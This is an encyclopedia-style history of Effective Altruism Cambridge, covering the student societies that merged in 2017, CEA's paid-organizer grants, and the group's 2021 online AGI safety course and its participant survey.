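# Effective Altruism Cambridge: a history of the university society and city group

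## The student societies that came first, to April 2017

Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) is a group in Cambridge, England, for people who want to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. It took its present name in April 2017, when three student societies at the University of Cambridge merged. *Effective Altruism Cambridge*, the group's page on the movement's main online forum, describes a community of "both students and non-students based in Cambridge". The group has no connection with those in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

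Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas and a movement about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible with one's money or career. Its followers ask, for example, how much good a pound does at one charity compared with another. The phrase dates from 2011.

Giving What We Can is the oldest of the organizations behind the Cambridge societies. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched it in Oxford in 2009, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to charities they believe are effective. The society grew slowly at first. It had 64 members after a year and reached 1,000 only in July 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015).

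80,000 Hours began in 2011 and advises people on careers that do the most good. Its name refers to the approximate length of a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was founded the same year, at first as an umbrella body for the other two. Its founders came up with the term "effective altruism" while setting it up, according to CEA's *Our history*. CEA later became a main source of support for local groups.

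Cambridge took up these ideas early. Timmons, a Dublin organizer interviewed in the student newspaper The University Times for *The Science of Giving a Damn* (2015), recalled that the movement "started off in Oxford, and then Cambridge", before it spread to other large British universities.

### The Giving What We Can chapter

The founding date of the Cambridge chapter of Giving What We Can is uncertain. The earliest dated record is a talk on 11 November 2011, the only entry in the *Giving What We Can: Cambridge* list on Talks.cam, the university's public calendar of talks. Andreas Mogensen, of All Souls College, Oxford, was to speak at the Cambridge Union, the student debating society. According to the summary in Talks.cam's *Giving Without Sacrifice*, he would review research on income, giving and happiness and argue that giving away 10% of one's income reduces wellbeing less than people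 expect, and may even be better for the giver than spending the money. So the chapter was active within about two years of Giving What We Can's founding.

It is harder to establish who ran it then. The list's only contact is a university username beginning "gjl", which would fit Greg Lewis, though this is an inference from the initials. According to Talks.cam's *Saving the world, and giving what we can, with Dr Greg Lewis*, Lewis volunteered for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours around the time of a medical degree at Cambridge, and later worked as a doctor and gave away about a third of the salary.

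The chapter's best-known early guest was Peter Singer, the Australian moral philosopher, who argues that people in rich countries have an obligation to help the global poor. His talk at the Union on 1 May 2013 was titled "Effective Altruism and Extreme Poverty". The chapter and the Union co-presented it and opened it to people who were not Union members, according to the Australian Times' *Peter Singer to talk at Cambridge on 'Effective Altruism'* (2013).

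Before the talk, Sophie Hermanns, Luke Ilott and others from the chapter interviewed Singer, and Markus Anderljung transcribed the conversation. The first part appeared that June as Giving What We Can's *Interview with Peter Singer* (2013). The students asked how much giving is enough. Singer said the ideal limit was the point at which giving more would make a person lose their job and end up giving less. For practical purposes, though, Singer wanted a standard that most people could meet and then work up from, such as the 10% pledge. The students also asked whether talk of ineffective charities might put people off giving altogether. Singer shared some of that worry. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, ranked only about 1% of the charities it had assessed as highly effective, and readers could easily conclude that the other 99% did no good, when GiveWell had claimed only that those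 charities had not demonstrated their effectiveness to its satisfaction.

By the autumn of 2013 a third-year student, Nick Robinson, led the chapter with a committee, according to *Making Cam-paign-bridge*, an article in the student newspaper Varsity. The article is undated online, but it appears to be the feature on student charities announced on the front page of Varsity (2013) for 15 November. The speakers that term included Frederick Mulder, an art dealer turned philanthropist. The committee was also preparing a "Giving Game", for which an anonymous donor had agreed to give £10 for each person who came. Attendees would not have to give any money themselves. They would hear presentations on two cost-effective charities, ask questions and then vote on which should get the donor's money.

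The chapter's clearest effect on the wider movement came a year later. In December 2014 and January 2015, 223 people joined Giving What We Can, nearly twice as many as in all of 2013. Giving What We Can's *Highlights from 2015* attributes this largely to a pledging event by students linked with the Cambridge chapter, and perhaps also to the season. Ravi Patel, a Cambridge medical student, led the event. Giving What We Can had also widened its pledge beyond global poverty around then, which probably accounts for some of the new members. *Giving What We Can New Year drive*, an appeal that seems to belong to this campaign, stressed that the pledge was not legally binding, that donors could choose their own charities, and that people could start with a smaller share for a few years. The drive returned the following winter, and Giving What We Can's *Do something incredible this New Year* (2015)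 promoted a video that the Cambridge chapter had made for it.

Students argued about the pledge in Varsity, apparently in the same winter of 2014–15 (the articles are undated, but one gives the membership as nearly a thousand). Zack Hassan, in *Why I'm giving 10 per cent of my income to charity*, put the average starting salary of a Cambridge graduate at £25,797 and reasoned that most could afford to give a tenth. Amy Hawkins, in *Why The Pledge is not enough*, objected that well-paid jobs in finance help to sustain the system that keeps people poor, and that donating part of the salary doesn't change that system. A third student replied in Varsity that this confused the pledge with "earning to give", which means choosing a lucrative job in order to donate more. People who take the pledge may do any job, and may give to groups that campaign for political change if the case for them is good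 enough. The reply answers Hawkins's objection to the pledge, but is less effective against her criticism of 80,000 Hours, which did at the time discuss earning to give as a serious option.

In October 2015, the chapter drew criticism for planning a poverty simulation called "Slum in the Cellars" with Empathy Action, a charity that runs such events. At Clare College on 20 October, students in "family units" would spend about two hours trying to earn enough for food, water, rent and sanitation while sending one member to school. Drinks in the bar would follow. Nungari Mwangi, president of the university's African Society, called the plan "an affront to the dignity of the people who actually live in poverty" and condemned the use of a black child's picture to advertise it, as Aftab Ali reported in *Cambridge student society forced to cancel 'poverty simulation' event after public backlash*.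 The plan's defenders included Jacob Williamson, who had taken part in a London version and told Varsity that acting out the struggle helped him understand it in a way that reading about it might not. The chapter cancelled the event and apologized.

The parent body apologized too. In its statement of 13 October, Giving What We Can (2015) wrote that nobody there had known of the plan, that students had organized it independently, and that the organization had grown too fast to vet every chapter's events. The Cambridge students evidently used Giving What We Can's name with very little supervision from it.

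### St John's Effective Altruists

Students at St John's College started their own society, St John's Effective Altruists, in 2012 as a college branch of the movement. As far as the dates show, it was the first Cambridge society to use "effective altruism" in its name. It ran socials, talks and discussion groups on subjects from international development to journalism. The college's page *St John's Effective Altruists* lists the 2016–17 committee, with Jamie Bernardi as president and Annanay Kapila as vice-president. Both later worked for the merged group.

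### 80,000 Hours: Cambridge

The careers society is much better documented. Talks.cam's *80,000 Hours: Cambridge* list gives Adam Gleave, Chris Cundy and Daniel Hong as its contacts, and Natalia Molina was the contact for several events in 2015–16. The society used the parent organization's research to advise students on the social impact of their career choices.

The Talks.cam archive lists 25 events from November 2014 to February 2017, excluding a duplicate entry in 2016–17. One event falls in the academic year 2014–15, 17 in 2015–16 and seven in 2016–17.

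The listing shows what the organizers planned, not who came, and two of the entries for 2015–16 still have "Speaker to be confirmed" in place of a name. It is also incomplete, since a notice for a later careers workshop mentions an earlier run in May, but the archive has no entry for May in any year. The single entry for 2014–15 may therefore reflect a quiet year, or only that nobody was posting events to the calendar.

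Most of the entries are evening talks of an hour or an hour and a half, and some of the speakers were famous well outside the movement:

- David Spiegelhalter, the statistician, on 10 November 2014
- Peter Singer, on 27 October 2015
- Max Roser, the economist behind the website Our World in Data, on 2 March 2016
- Jon Snow, the presenter of Channel 4 News, on 21 October 2016
- Alan Rusbridger, the former editor of *The Guardian*, on 30 January 2017

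Singer may not have attended in person. Talks.cam's *The most good you can do* lists a ten-minute video of him followed by 50 minutes of questions, and a similar session, listed in Talks.cam's *Q&A with Peter Singer*, was to be held over Skype.

Other events were aimed at narrower audiences. In November 2015 the society invited Raising for Effective Giving, a community of professional poker players who pledge 2% of their gross winnings to charity. The Cambridge University Poker Society was to explain how to earn and give as a player, according to Talks.cam's *Building a movement for effective giving*. Fourteen of the 25 events were held at St John's, the college with its own effective altruism society, though the calendar does not include a reason for the choice of venue.

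The careers workshops were much longer. Ben Todd, co-founder and executive director of 80,000 Hours, was to lead two free five-hour workshops in January 2016, one on a Friday and one on a Sunday. According to Talks.cam's *What will you do with YOUR 80,000 Hours?*, participants were meant to leave with a plan and clear next steps. Peter McIntyre, also of 80,000 Hours, was scheduled to lead four-hour sessions on three Sunday afternoons in October 2016. An earlier session with Rob Wiblin, the organization's director of research, in November 2015 was shorter.

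Talks.cam's *Make your career matter*, which appears to be the notice for McIntyre's sessions, outlines an afternoon that would begin with psychological research on what makes work satisfying, then turn to which careers do the most good and which first jobs leave a person best placed later on. Participants would spend the remaining time making a plan and learning how to get the jobs in it. The notice also gives the only attendance figure for any of this, over 100 people across the January and May runs. The figure comes from the organizers' own advertisement, but it is respectable for an afternoon careers class.

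### Fuse and the merger

The third society, Future of Sentience Cambridge, or Fuse, is the most obscure. ("Sentience" is the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain.) Its Talks.cam entry lists one contact, Gen Sandle, and one event, "Humanity's Greatest Threats - and How You Can Help Tackle Them", held at Jesus College on 14 October 2016. The speakers were the astronomer Martin Rees, Jess Whittlestone, Edward Perello and Catherine Rhodes. The event's title suggests that the society was for people worried about large risks to humanity's future, which was not the main focus of either of the other two societies. Its founders and stated aims are unknown.

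The other two societies were already working together. On 13 October 2016, the evening before the Fuse event, they jointly hosted David Goldberg of Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs pledge to give charity at least 2% of what they personally make from selling a company. The Talks.cam notice, *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years*, is part of a series called "Effective Altruism: Cambridge", so the name was in use about six months before the merger.

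The same series included a panel on the 10% pledge in early 2017. According to Talks.cam's *Pledge Panel*, 17 Cambridge students had taken the pledge over the Christmas holidays, joining 130 of the university's students and graduates who had already done so. Giving What We Can then had just over 2,600 members worldwide, so around one in twenty came from Cambridge. The student societies' events could also reach city residents. One panellist, Adam Nightingale, was an engineering consultant in the city who had taken the pledge at a similar event a year before.

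The merger is known from an invitation on Talks.cam, *EA: Cambridge Launch Event*, which said that Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours were "joining forces", together with Fuse, to become Effective Altruism Cambridge. The launch party was planned for 8 to 11 p.m. on Friday 28 April in the Butterfield Café at Downing College, with free soft drinks and pizza. The invitation gives no year, but between 2007 and 2022, 28 April fell on a Friday only in 2017. The older careers listing also stops in February 2017, so 2017 is a safe inference.

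The organizers gave no reason for merging beyond "joining forces", but one reason may have been overlap between the three societies, which were presumably drawing on much the same audience and volunteers. Within four days at the start of term in October 2016, students could have gone to the joint Founders Pledge talk on the Thursday, Fuse's panel on the Friday and a careers workshop on the Sunday. The invitation does not list St John's Effective Altruists, and it is unclear whether that group carried on separately. People from it did join the merged society's work. The contact for the launch was A. Kapila, almost certainly the college society's vice-president, and in January 2018 Bernardi was due to run a careers workshop for the merged society with Clare Donaldson, according to Talks.cam.

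## One society run by volunteers, 2017 to 2020

The merged society began with much the same people and methods as the societies it replaced. A. Kapila, the contact for the launch party, was still the contact for its events in the spring of 2018, and evening talks made up most of its public programme. Volunteers ran it at first, but a full-time organizer started work in 2018, and CEA was probably paying for the post from that autumn.

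The Cambridge Graduate Union, which represented the university's postgraduates, had an undated entry for the society on its website. The entry describes a local chapter for people who want to help others as much as possible "through charitable giving or through our careers", the subjects of the two larger societies in the merger. It does not mention large risks to humanity, which were apparently Fuse's subject.

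### The first autumn

The earliest dated talk after the launch party was scheduled for 20 September 2017. Peter Sherratt of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, was due to speak for the society at Jesus College, according to Talks.cam's *Alcock Room, Jesus College, Cambridge*. Term had not begun and most undergraduates were away, so the timing suited postgraduates and city residents better.

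William MacAskill, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, spoke at the Cambridge Union on Friday 13 October. The society wrote in its Talks.cam listing, *How to Do Good Better. Meet William MacAskill*, that of all the hours a person had in Cambridge, "this hour could have the greatest impact on your world outlook and ...". The society opened the talk to people who were not Union members, as the Giving What We Can chapter had done for Peter Singer in 2013.

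The audience filled the floor of the chamber but left plenty of room in the balcony, according to Cambridge Clarion's eyewitness report, *‘Effective altruism’ author speaks in Cambridge*. "Seb" from the society, who may have been Sebastian Oehm, introduced MacAskill. Oehm was one of the students who had taken the 10% pledge over the previous Christmas. He had explained the decision in The Tab, a student news site, according to Talks.cam.

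MacAskill told the audience that he gave away everything he earned above £25,000 after tax. Someone asked whether a violent revolution against capitalism would be justified. MacAskill replied that talk of abolishing global capitalism was "way too abstract and vague", and that socialist governments in poor countries had a bad record. When the Cambridge Clarion reporter asked afterwards for examples, he named "most of sub-Saharan Africa", then Ethiopia in the 1970s, and added that Deng Xiaoping's market reforms had done a lot of good in China. One country is weak evidence for a claim about most of a continent. His answer also did not address Amy Hawkins's milder objection in Varsity that donations leave an unjust economic system as it was, which people can believe without wanting a revolution.

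Michael Plant, of the University of Oxford, spoke on 7 November. His talk, "Where are all the Happy People?", was in a lecture theatre on Mill Lane, according to Talks.cam's *8 Mill Lane, Lecture Theatre 1*.

### The pledge evenings

The society also ran smaller events at which people who had taken the 10% pledge talked about it. At the first, on Thursday 16 November 2017, three current and former Cambridge students were to explain briefly why they had pledged and how they found it in practice, then take questions over free food and drinks, according to Talks.cam's *Giving 10%* (2017). The society promised pizza and beer at the second, which was in the common room at Jesus College. Talks.cam's *Jesus College JCR* gives the date as Tuesday 6 March 2018. The speakers were Georgia, a consultant from London; Ben, a PhD student in environmental economics at Cambridge; and Tim, an engineering PhD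 student at Imperial College London.

The organizers acknowledged in the advertisement that readers might wonder whether the pledge would change anything, whether it was necessary, and what an "effective cause" was. Readers might also think 10% was a lot to promise before they had a job. By March the organizers had added that a pledge might sound "elitist", according to Talks.cam's *Giving 10%*. This was a sensible way to recruit, because doubtful students could see that they were welcome before making up their minds, and could question people only a little older than themselves. But all the speakers had taken the pledge, and neither evening appears to have included anyone who had decided against the pledge or regretted taking it.

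Both evenings were open to people with no connection to the university. The first was in the office of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats, such as engineered pandemics, that could end civilization or the human species. The evening was about giving, but the venue suggests that the society was on good terms with someone at the centre.

The evenings probably did not produce many new pledges. The March listing counts 140 Cambridge students among more than 3,000 people who had taken the pledge, and the November one gives "over 140", but the organizers had already counted 147 in January 2017. That total included graduates, and the later ones probably did too, since the university is unlikely to have had 140 pledgers enrolled at once. Either the number in Cambridge had hardly grown in a year or, more likely, the organizers were reusing an old figure. Giving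 What We Can's worldwide membership grew by at least 400 in the same period.

Members also made the case for effective altruism to other local groups. Amrit Sidhu-Brar was to speak at a free, undated Cambridge Skeptics event about how to choose between causes and how researchers judge which projects work best. The advertisement, *Effective Altruism*, was aimed at people who already cared about evidence, and claimed that the best ways of doing good are "astronomically more effective" than most.

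### Why CEA wanted to pay organizers

Less than two weeks before the second pledge evening, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it would pay people to do this kind of work. Its Community Building Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. The default for a full-time organizer was $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses, according to CEA's *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018).

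CEA argued that only local groups gave people in the movement regular in-person contact, which spread information and kept them motivated. It also believed that a few large, established groups did far more good than the average group. CEA and similar bodies had mostly helped new groups start or given many groups a little help. CEA now wanted to improve some of the most promising groups, and it proposed to judge them by how involved their core members were and how well those members understood the ideas, rather than by attendance.

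When hbesceli (2018), evidently Harri Besceli, who ran the programme, posted the announcement on the movement's forum, a reader asked what more a paid organizer could do. Someone from another local group replied that good talks and long conversations about careers took a lot of time, and that everyone in that group had other commitments, such as earning a living. Another reply was that even the largest groups reached only a fraction of the people they were meant for, so more hours of work should bring more of them in. But one commenter reported that EA London, which already had paid staff, estimated that in its first paid year it had achieved about half as much per pound as an established organization such as 80,000 Hours. Another commenter doubted that the comparison made sense.

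CEA had considered similar plans before and rejected them, partly because of a problem it called "entrenchment". Once a town has a stable group, people rarely start a second one. This avoids pointless competition, but it can also prevent a better group from forming later. Paying full-time organizers strengthens the first group's position, so by funding a group now, CEA might lose the chance to fund a better one in future.

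In Cambridge, much of this had happened before any grant arrived, because the 2017 merger had left one main society in place of three. CEA said it was going ahead anyway because the movement had grown, some groups had impressed it, it better understood what made a group succeed, and money was easier to find than skilled people. None of these reasons removes the danger of entrenchment. CEA's best protection against it was to treat the grants as an experiment and limit them to a year at most. CEA could then decline to renew a grant, although that would not create a better group to replace the old one.

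By October 2018 CEA had made 22 offers worth $623,000 in total, an average of about $28,000. Eighteen were for individuals working on their groups, and four were for projects or general expenses. CEA offered much more than it had planned because the applicants were better than it had expected and it had lowered its estimate of the risk of indirect harm, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018).

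CEA judged grants mainly by their effect on members' careers. In the first year it would count how many members applied for internships or graduate programmes in "priority areas" and reached at least the interview stage, and after that, how many went on to work in those areas. CEA acknowledged that this could lead organizers to push people towards jobs that did not suit them, turn to risky mass publicity, or stop questioning whether career changes were the right goal. It hoped to limit these harms by giving credit for other results, such as donations, case by case.

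The test drew criticism on the forum. CEA had based its list of approved careers on the priorities of 80,000 Hours, and one critic objected that someone who moved into work on global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would not count, although 54% of people in a survey of the movement had chosen one of these as the most important cause. CEA replied that it had already broadened the list and now expected to count any job with an organization on the 80,000 Hours job board, which included poverty and animal charities. This answered much of the objection, but a group would still have had to argue afterwards for credit for its pledge evenings, when it would have received credit automatically for sending students to job interviews.

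### Cambridge's first paid organizers

No Cambridge organizer appears to have had a salary when the programme began. In February 2018, a commenter listed the groups with paid staff, including London, Geneva and Sweden, but did not name Cambridge.

That changed within the year. Eve McCormick, who had helped with the group while studying early medieval history, languages and literature, finished at Cambridge in June 2018 and then worked for it full-time for three years. The group must also have received one of the first grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), because CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) includes it among the groups whose funding CEA agreed to renew in October 2019. The renewal, which was subject to final checks, covered the equivalent of one and a half full-time organizers for a year. The size of the first grant is unknown.

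Hear This Idea's *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism*, the notes to a podcast interview from 2020 or later, calls McCormick the group's co-director and a recipient of a CEA grant. At least one other person therefore shared the leadership, but their name is unknown. McCormick's introduction to effective altruism covered careers as well as donations. It included "replaceability", the idea that before taking a job to do good, people should ask whether somebody else would do it just as well.

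Paid staff made it easier to run different events for different people. While McCormick was an organizer, the group began holding pub socials for postgraduates and non-students. It had been recording the balance of men and women at its events for several years. Men heavily outnumbered women at nearly all the new socials, and at least two women deeply involved in the group told McCormick they did not feel comfortable at them.

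The group was also coming to depend on a single funder, CEA. By July 2019, two other organizations that had supported local groups, the Local Effective Altruism Network and the Effective Altruism Foundation, had moved away from direct support (Glass, 2019, *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants*). CEA was setting higher standards for new grants, partly because it had raised slightly less money than it expected.

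### The 2020 hiring round

In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) went further and looked for organizers itself, running open hiring rounds with the groups in New York City and Cambridge, according to *CEA's community building grants are becoming more targeted*, a 2021 post. The month of the Cambridge round is unknown, but a CEA job advertisement for a programme manager to start around June 2021 confirms that the rounds took place "last year". The advertisement lists Oxford, Stanford and London as examples of groups that full-time organizers had strengthened, but it doesn't list Cambridge, which CEA had been funding since the programme began.

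CEA still had only modest evidence that paying organizers worked. It surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its major grants in 2019, and judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. It rated the group's influence as weak in 64 of these cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three (MaxDalton, 2020, *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*). CEA was evaluating its own grants and relied on what members reported about themselves. Cambridge's grant may have been one of the ten.

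By the end of 2020 Cambridge was also one of six university groups trying out CEA's new introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and small-group discussions. The others were Oxford, Stanford, Yale, MIT and Brown, and the six had about 200 participants in total. This is the earliest introductory fellowship at Cambridge with a known date, but the group may have run others before it.

The two hiring rounds produced three full-time organizers: Arushi Gupta, Aaron Mayer and Dewi Erwan. MaxDalton did not state who went to which city, but Erwan later worked for the Cambridge group and was presumably the person hired there. CEA thought the grants would probably not have gone ahead without its help in finding organizers. The searches took up much of its staff's time, and in August 2020 CEA closed the programme to most new applicants while it reviewed how the grants were working.

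## Paid staff and an online AI safety course, 2020 to early 2022

Dewi Erwan, who joined EA Cambridge through CEA's hiring round, probably started work in the autumn of 2020. Erwan finished a master's degree at Durham University that September, according to *Dewi E*, a profile in the business directory The Org. By November, Erwan was discussing AI safety in Cambridge with a researcher at the university. That conversation led to AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most tasks. By the following summer, the Cambridge group was teaching 168 participants, most of them outside the UK.

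### The first team and the company

Erwan joined Eve McCormick, who had worked for the group full-time since 2018. They overlapped for about a year at most. McCormick left around the summer of 2021 for a job on CEA's community health team, which handles conflicts and other problems within the movement.

Jamie Bernardi, the former president of St John's Effective Altruists, took longer to return to this work. After graduating in physics in 2019, Bernardi joined Audio Analytic, a Cambridge company, and wrote software that recognized sounds such as breaking glass. During the pandemic Bernardi also worked part-time with researchers in Oxford on an algorithm that would ask a person for help when it predicted that an action might cause harm. In *Jamie Bernardi*, a 2023 article for the St John's College magazine, Bernardi recalled leaving the company to do this research full-time, meeting Erwan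 and Will Saunter in Cambridge, and starting to run the AI safety courses in 2021.

That was probably late in the year. Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum, wrote in November 2021 that Erwan ran the programme, and Erwan regretted not having a proper team that summer. Less is known about Saunter, who entered St John's in 2017. A photograph in Bernardi's article shows the two of them on their way to San Francisco to meet people working on AI and on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products). Bernardi worked on AI, so Saunter may have been responsible for the work on alternative proteins.

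On 30 September 2021 the organizers registered Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, a community interest company (a UK company that must serve a community purpose). The Companies House record, *MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC*, uses the company's later name. The first directors were McCormick and Erwan (full surname Erwan Humphreys), and the secretary was Amrit Sidhu-Brar, the speaker at the Cambridge Skeptics event. Companies House does not list Bernardi or Saunter among the company's officers. McCormick remained a director until June 2023, apparently while working for CEA, which had been the group's main funder.

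The pandemic's effect on the group's local events is harder to establish, because there are no known attendance figures for Cambridge in 2020. Across the movement, about 12,300 people came to at least one local group event in 2020, down from about 14,500 in 2019, according to MaxDalton. But attendance rose from about 2,000 to about 2,500 at the university groups CEA was focusing on. Attendance at Cambridge, which was trying out CEA's new fellowship, may have held up better than at most groups. Pub socials could not have gone ahead during the lockdowns. Much of the group's work moved online, and by summer 2021 it was paying for four Zoom accounts because sessions of its programmes clashed.

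### From a reading group to a course

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group, apparently the one Bernardi was running. Members read a technical paper or a blog post and met to discuss it. It was unclear whether they needed to know any machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Many newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back. Experienced members also got little out of it, because they kept having to explain the same basic ideas.

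There were few other ways to learn. Bernardi later recalled that beginners were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum's posts were in no particular order, and a beginner could not easily tell the important ones from half-finished ideas. Talking to researchers took up the researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of asking a foolish question.

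In November 2020, Erwan discussed the problem with Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, who offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ngo chose existing articles, papers and videos instead of writing new material, partly for lack of time and partly because the format came from the introductory fellowships that university groups already ran.

This choice was probably important. A year later, the founder of RAISE, an earlier AI safety teaching project that had failed, was surprised to conclude that it explained the difference between the two projects better than money or senior staff did. RAISE had tried to write its own material, while the Cambridge organizers could concentrate on running the course.

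The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Erwan invited the leaders of AI safety groups around the world to try the curriculum, so that they could lead discussions in later rounds. Ten signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, each led a group of five for seven weeks. Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially, and in late May Erwan opened applications to everyone.

Bernardi later gave a different account of how the course moved online, in which Erwan tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge and was preparing a larger one there "when the pandemic happened", so Erwan opened applications online, "partly by accident". Erwan's version is more likely to be right. Erwan ran both rounds and wrote about them within months, in late 2021. Bernardi wrote after BlueDot Impact, the organization that later took over the course, had been running for some time, and noted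 that parts of the story were from memory. The dates also make Bernardi's version less likely, since the pandemic began well before Erwan and Ngo spoke. A later lockdown may still have ended plans for a larger course in Cambridge, but Erwan mentioned lockdowns only as a possible reason why so many people applied.

BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives a shorter account, in which the organization "started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge". It omits that the course came after the reading group, in response to its failings.

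### The summer round

Erwan expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. The exact number is uncertain, because Erwan gave it as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi later remembered 230. The organizers accepted 168 people, limited by the number of discussion facilitators.

They ranked the participants by knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. They then put people with similar rankings into batches of 15 and matched each batch with three facilitators. Thomas Woodside wrote a program that compared everyone's free hours and split each batch into three groups of five.

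The course began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo for people new to machine learning. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met in groups on Zoom for an hour and a half. Those more interested in policy could spend the last three weeks on AI governance. Afterwards, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project.

Five of the 28 facilitators led two groups each. By Erwan's rough classification, 11 of the 28 had an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, and only four had a doctorate or professional experience in machine learning. Many participants were therefore learning from people only a little ahead of them, as at the society's pledge evenings, though all the facilitators had already read about AI safety.

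The curriculum that Ngo published that November for the next round gives a good idea of what they studied. The first half was about why AGI might be dangerous. One week covered two ways an AI system could end up with the wrong goals. Its designers might reward the wrong behaviour (a failure of "outer alignment"), or they might reward the right behaviour and still produce a system that had learned to pursue something else (a failure of "inner alignment"). Summer participants often wrote that they were still confused about this distinction at the end of the course. The second half covered possible remedies, such as training systems on human feedback, having two systems debate so that a person can judge between them, and studying the inner workings of neural networks.

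The course was an introduction to the field by people who already thought the danger was real. A participant in the pilot pointed out that the new required readings for one week assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals, a disputed step in the argument. Ngo agreed and changed a reading. Erwan wondered whether there should be a separate programme to weigh the arguments for and against, but left the question open.

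### What the survey found

About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, a good result for a free online course in midsummer. Bernardi later compared the course's completion rate with the roughly 20% typical of large open courses, but those accept anyone who signs up, while the Cambridge organizers turned away more than a third of their applicants.

Eighty-three participants answered a survey at the end of the course. Their median age was 24, and 82% of those who gave their gender were men. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 8.5 out of 10, the readings at 7.5, the projects at 6.6 and the written exercises at 5.7. Most of the low ratings for projects came from people who had not finished one. Forty-two per cent of respondents were more worried about the risks from AI than before the course, 5% were less worried,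 and nearly all the rest had not changed their minds.

On average, participants put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it. Erwan treated this increase as a sign of the course's impact but acknowledged that the replies might not be representative. Half of the participants did not reply, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to, so the figures cannot show how much the course changed anyone's plans.

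Those who did reply gave both figures after the course, so the first relied on memory. Erwan asked this way because applicants might have exaggerated their interest to get a place. But people who had just enjoyed seven weeks of discussion might have remembered being less committed than they were.

There was also no comparison group. People who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested in it, and some of them would have become more committed that summer by reading on their own. Asking the 90 or 100 rejected applicants the same questions would have given a rough comparison, though the organizers had not rejected them at random.

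A rise was also not always the right result. One participant who had considered AI safety work for five years decided during the course that it was a poor fit, which was useful to learn but would have lowered the average.

The facilitators' impressions have similar limits. Fifteen of the 28 replied, and they estimated that an average of 1.5 members of each group were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. They could not have known how many of those people would have done so anyway.

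### Mistakes and objections

Erwan published a long list of mistakes and thought many came from not building a proper team. Rearranging missed sessions and organizing speakers took much of the time. The application form asked open-ended questions, which some people answered at length and others in a sentence, so decisions were inconsistent and Erwan probably rejected good candidates for being brief.

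The scheduling software confused people outside the British time zone and gave those in India only one hour to choose from. There were only two social events, with about ten people at each, although many participants said they valued meeting others. Erwan did not publicize project details until about the sixth week. A talk on how research leads to practical results, which would have helped people choose a project, came near the end of the project period. Attendance at a few discussion groups gradually fell to zero.

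Most of these were administrative problems that a larger staff could fix. Bernardi later described two early objections to running the course at all.

Some people already working in AI safety thought the course was unnecessary, because anyone serious could learn from the original papers and posts, as they had. Bernardi conceded that people willing to do this were likely to make good researchers, but argued that a curriculum would save even them time, and that without one they might miss the most important ideas. The field would also eventually need many more people, and newcomers could criticize its ideas more easily once somebody had set them out in order. These are good answers, although Bernardi also admitted that there were then few places to continue learning after the course.

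The other objection was that the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable at the time, but replied that most applicants seemed to want to work on safety. Bernardi also argued that after ChatGPT's release, AGI was in the news so often that one course could add little to the attention.

Neither reply is a strong defence of the 2021 decision. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it could not have justified that decision. The other reply relies on what people wrote when applying for a place, which Erwan had good reason to distrust. Erwan also counted participants who joined machine learning laboratories as successes of the course, without saying whether they worked on safety. Bernardi accepted that the replies had not satisfied everyone, but believed that making the field easier to enter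 was worth the risk.

### The grants of 2021 and 2022

The group now raised money from more than one source. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects supporting the effective altruism community, gave it $50,450 to pay ten people to research threats to humanity's survival for eight weeks in the summer of 2021. This was the first summer research fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which later became a separate organization. The programme seemed to have gone well, according to the fund's account of its grants, *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). Buck Shlegeris, who had assessed the application, based this on survey data and a "rough sense of the fellows".

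Between September and December 2021, the fund made a much larger grant, giving the new company $200,000 for an office, full-time staff and payments to the facilitators of its fellowships. It was the fourth-largest grant reported in *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022). The student group at University College London received about a tenth as much. Shlegeris called the AI safety course "very valuable" and the people running the Cambridge group "energetic, enterprising, and competent". The fund had therefore come to see Cambridge as a place to start new projects as well as a local group that needed an organizer.

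It is not known how many people the company hired with the grant, but it held a hiring round, for which Jamie B, evidently Bernardi, wrote a guide to moving to Cambridge. It also had an office by 2022, when BlueDot Impact was conceived there. It had already planned to offer facilitators an optional stipend of £800 each for the next round of the AI safety course, from January to March 2022. By then other groups were running the course themselves, including a new one at Georgia Tech in the United States.

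Even with the new funding, the group still depended on a small circle of people who decided on its grants. In 2020 the Infrastructure Fund was part of a CEA programme, although CEA was considering separating it. In 2021 the fund was short of money and expected to rely on Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker.

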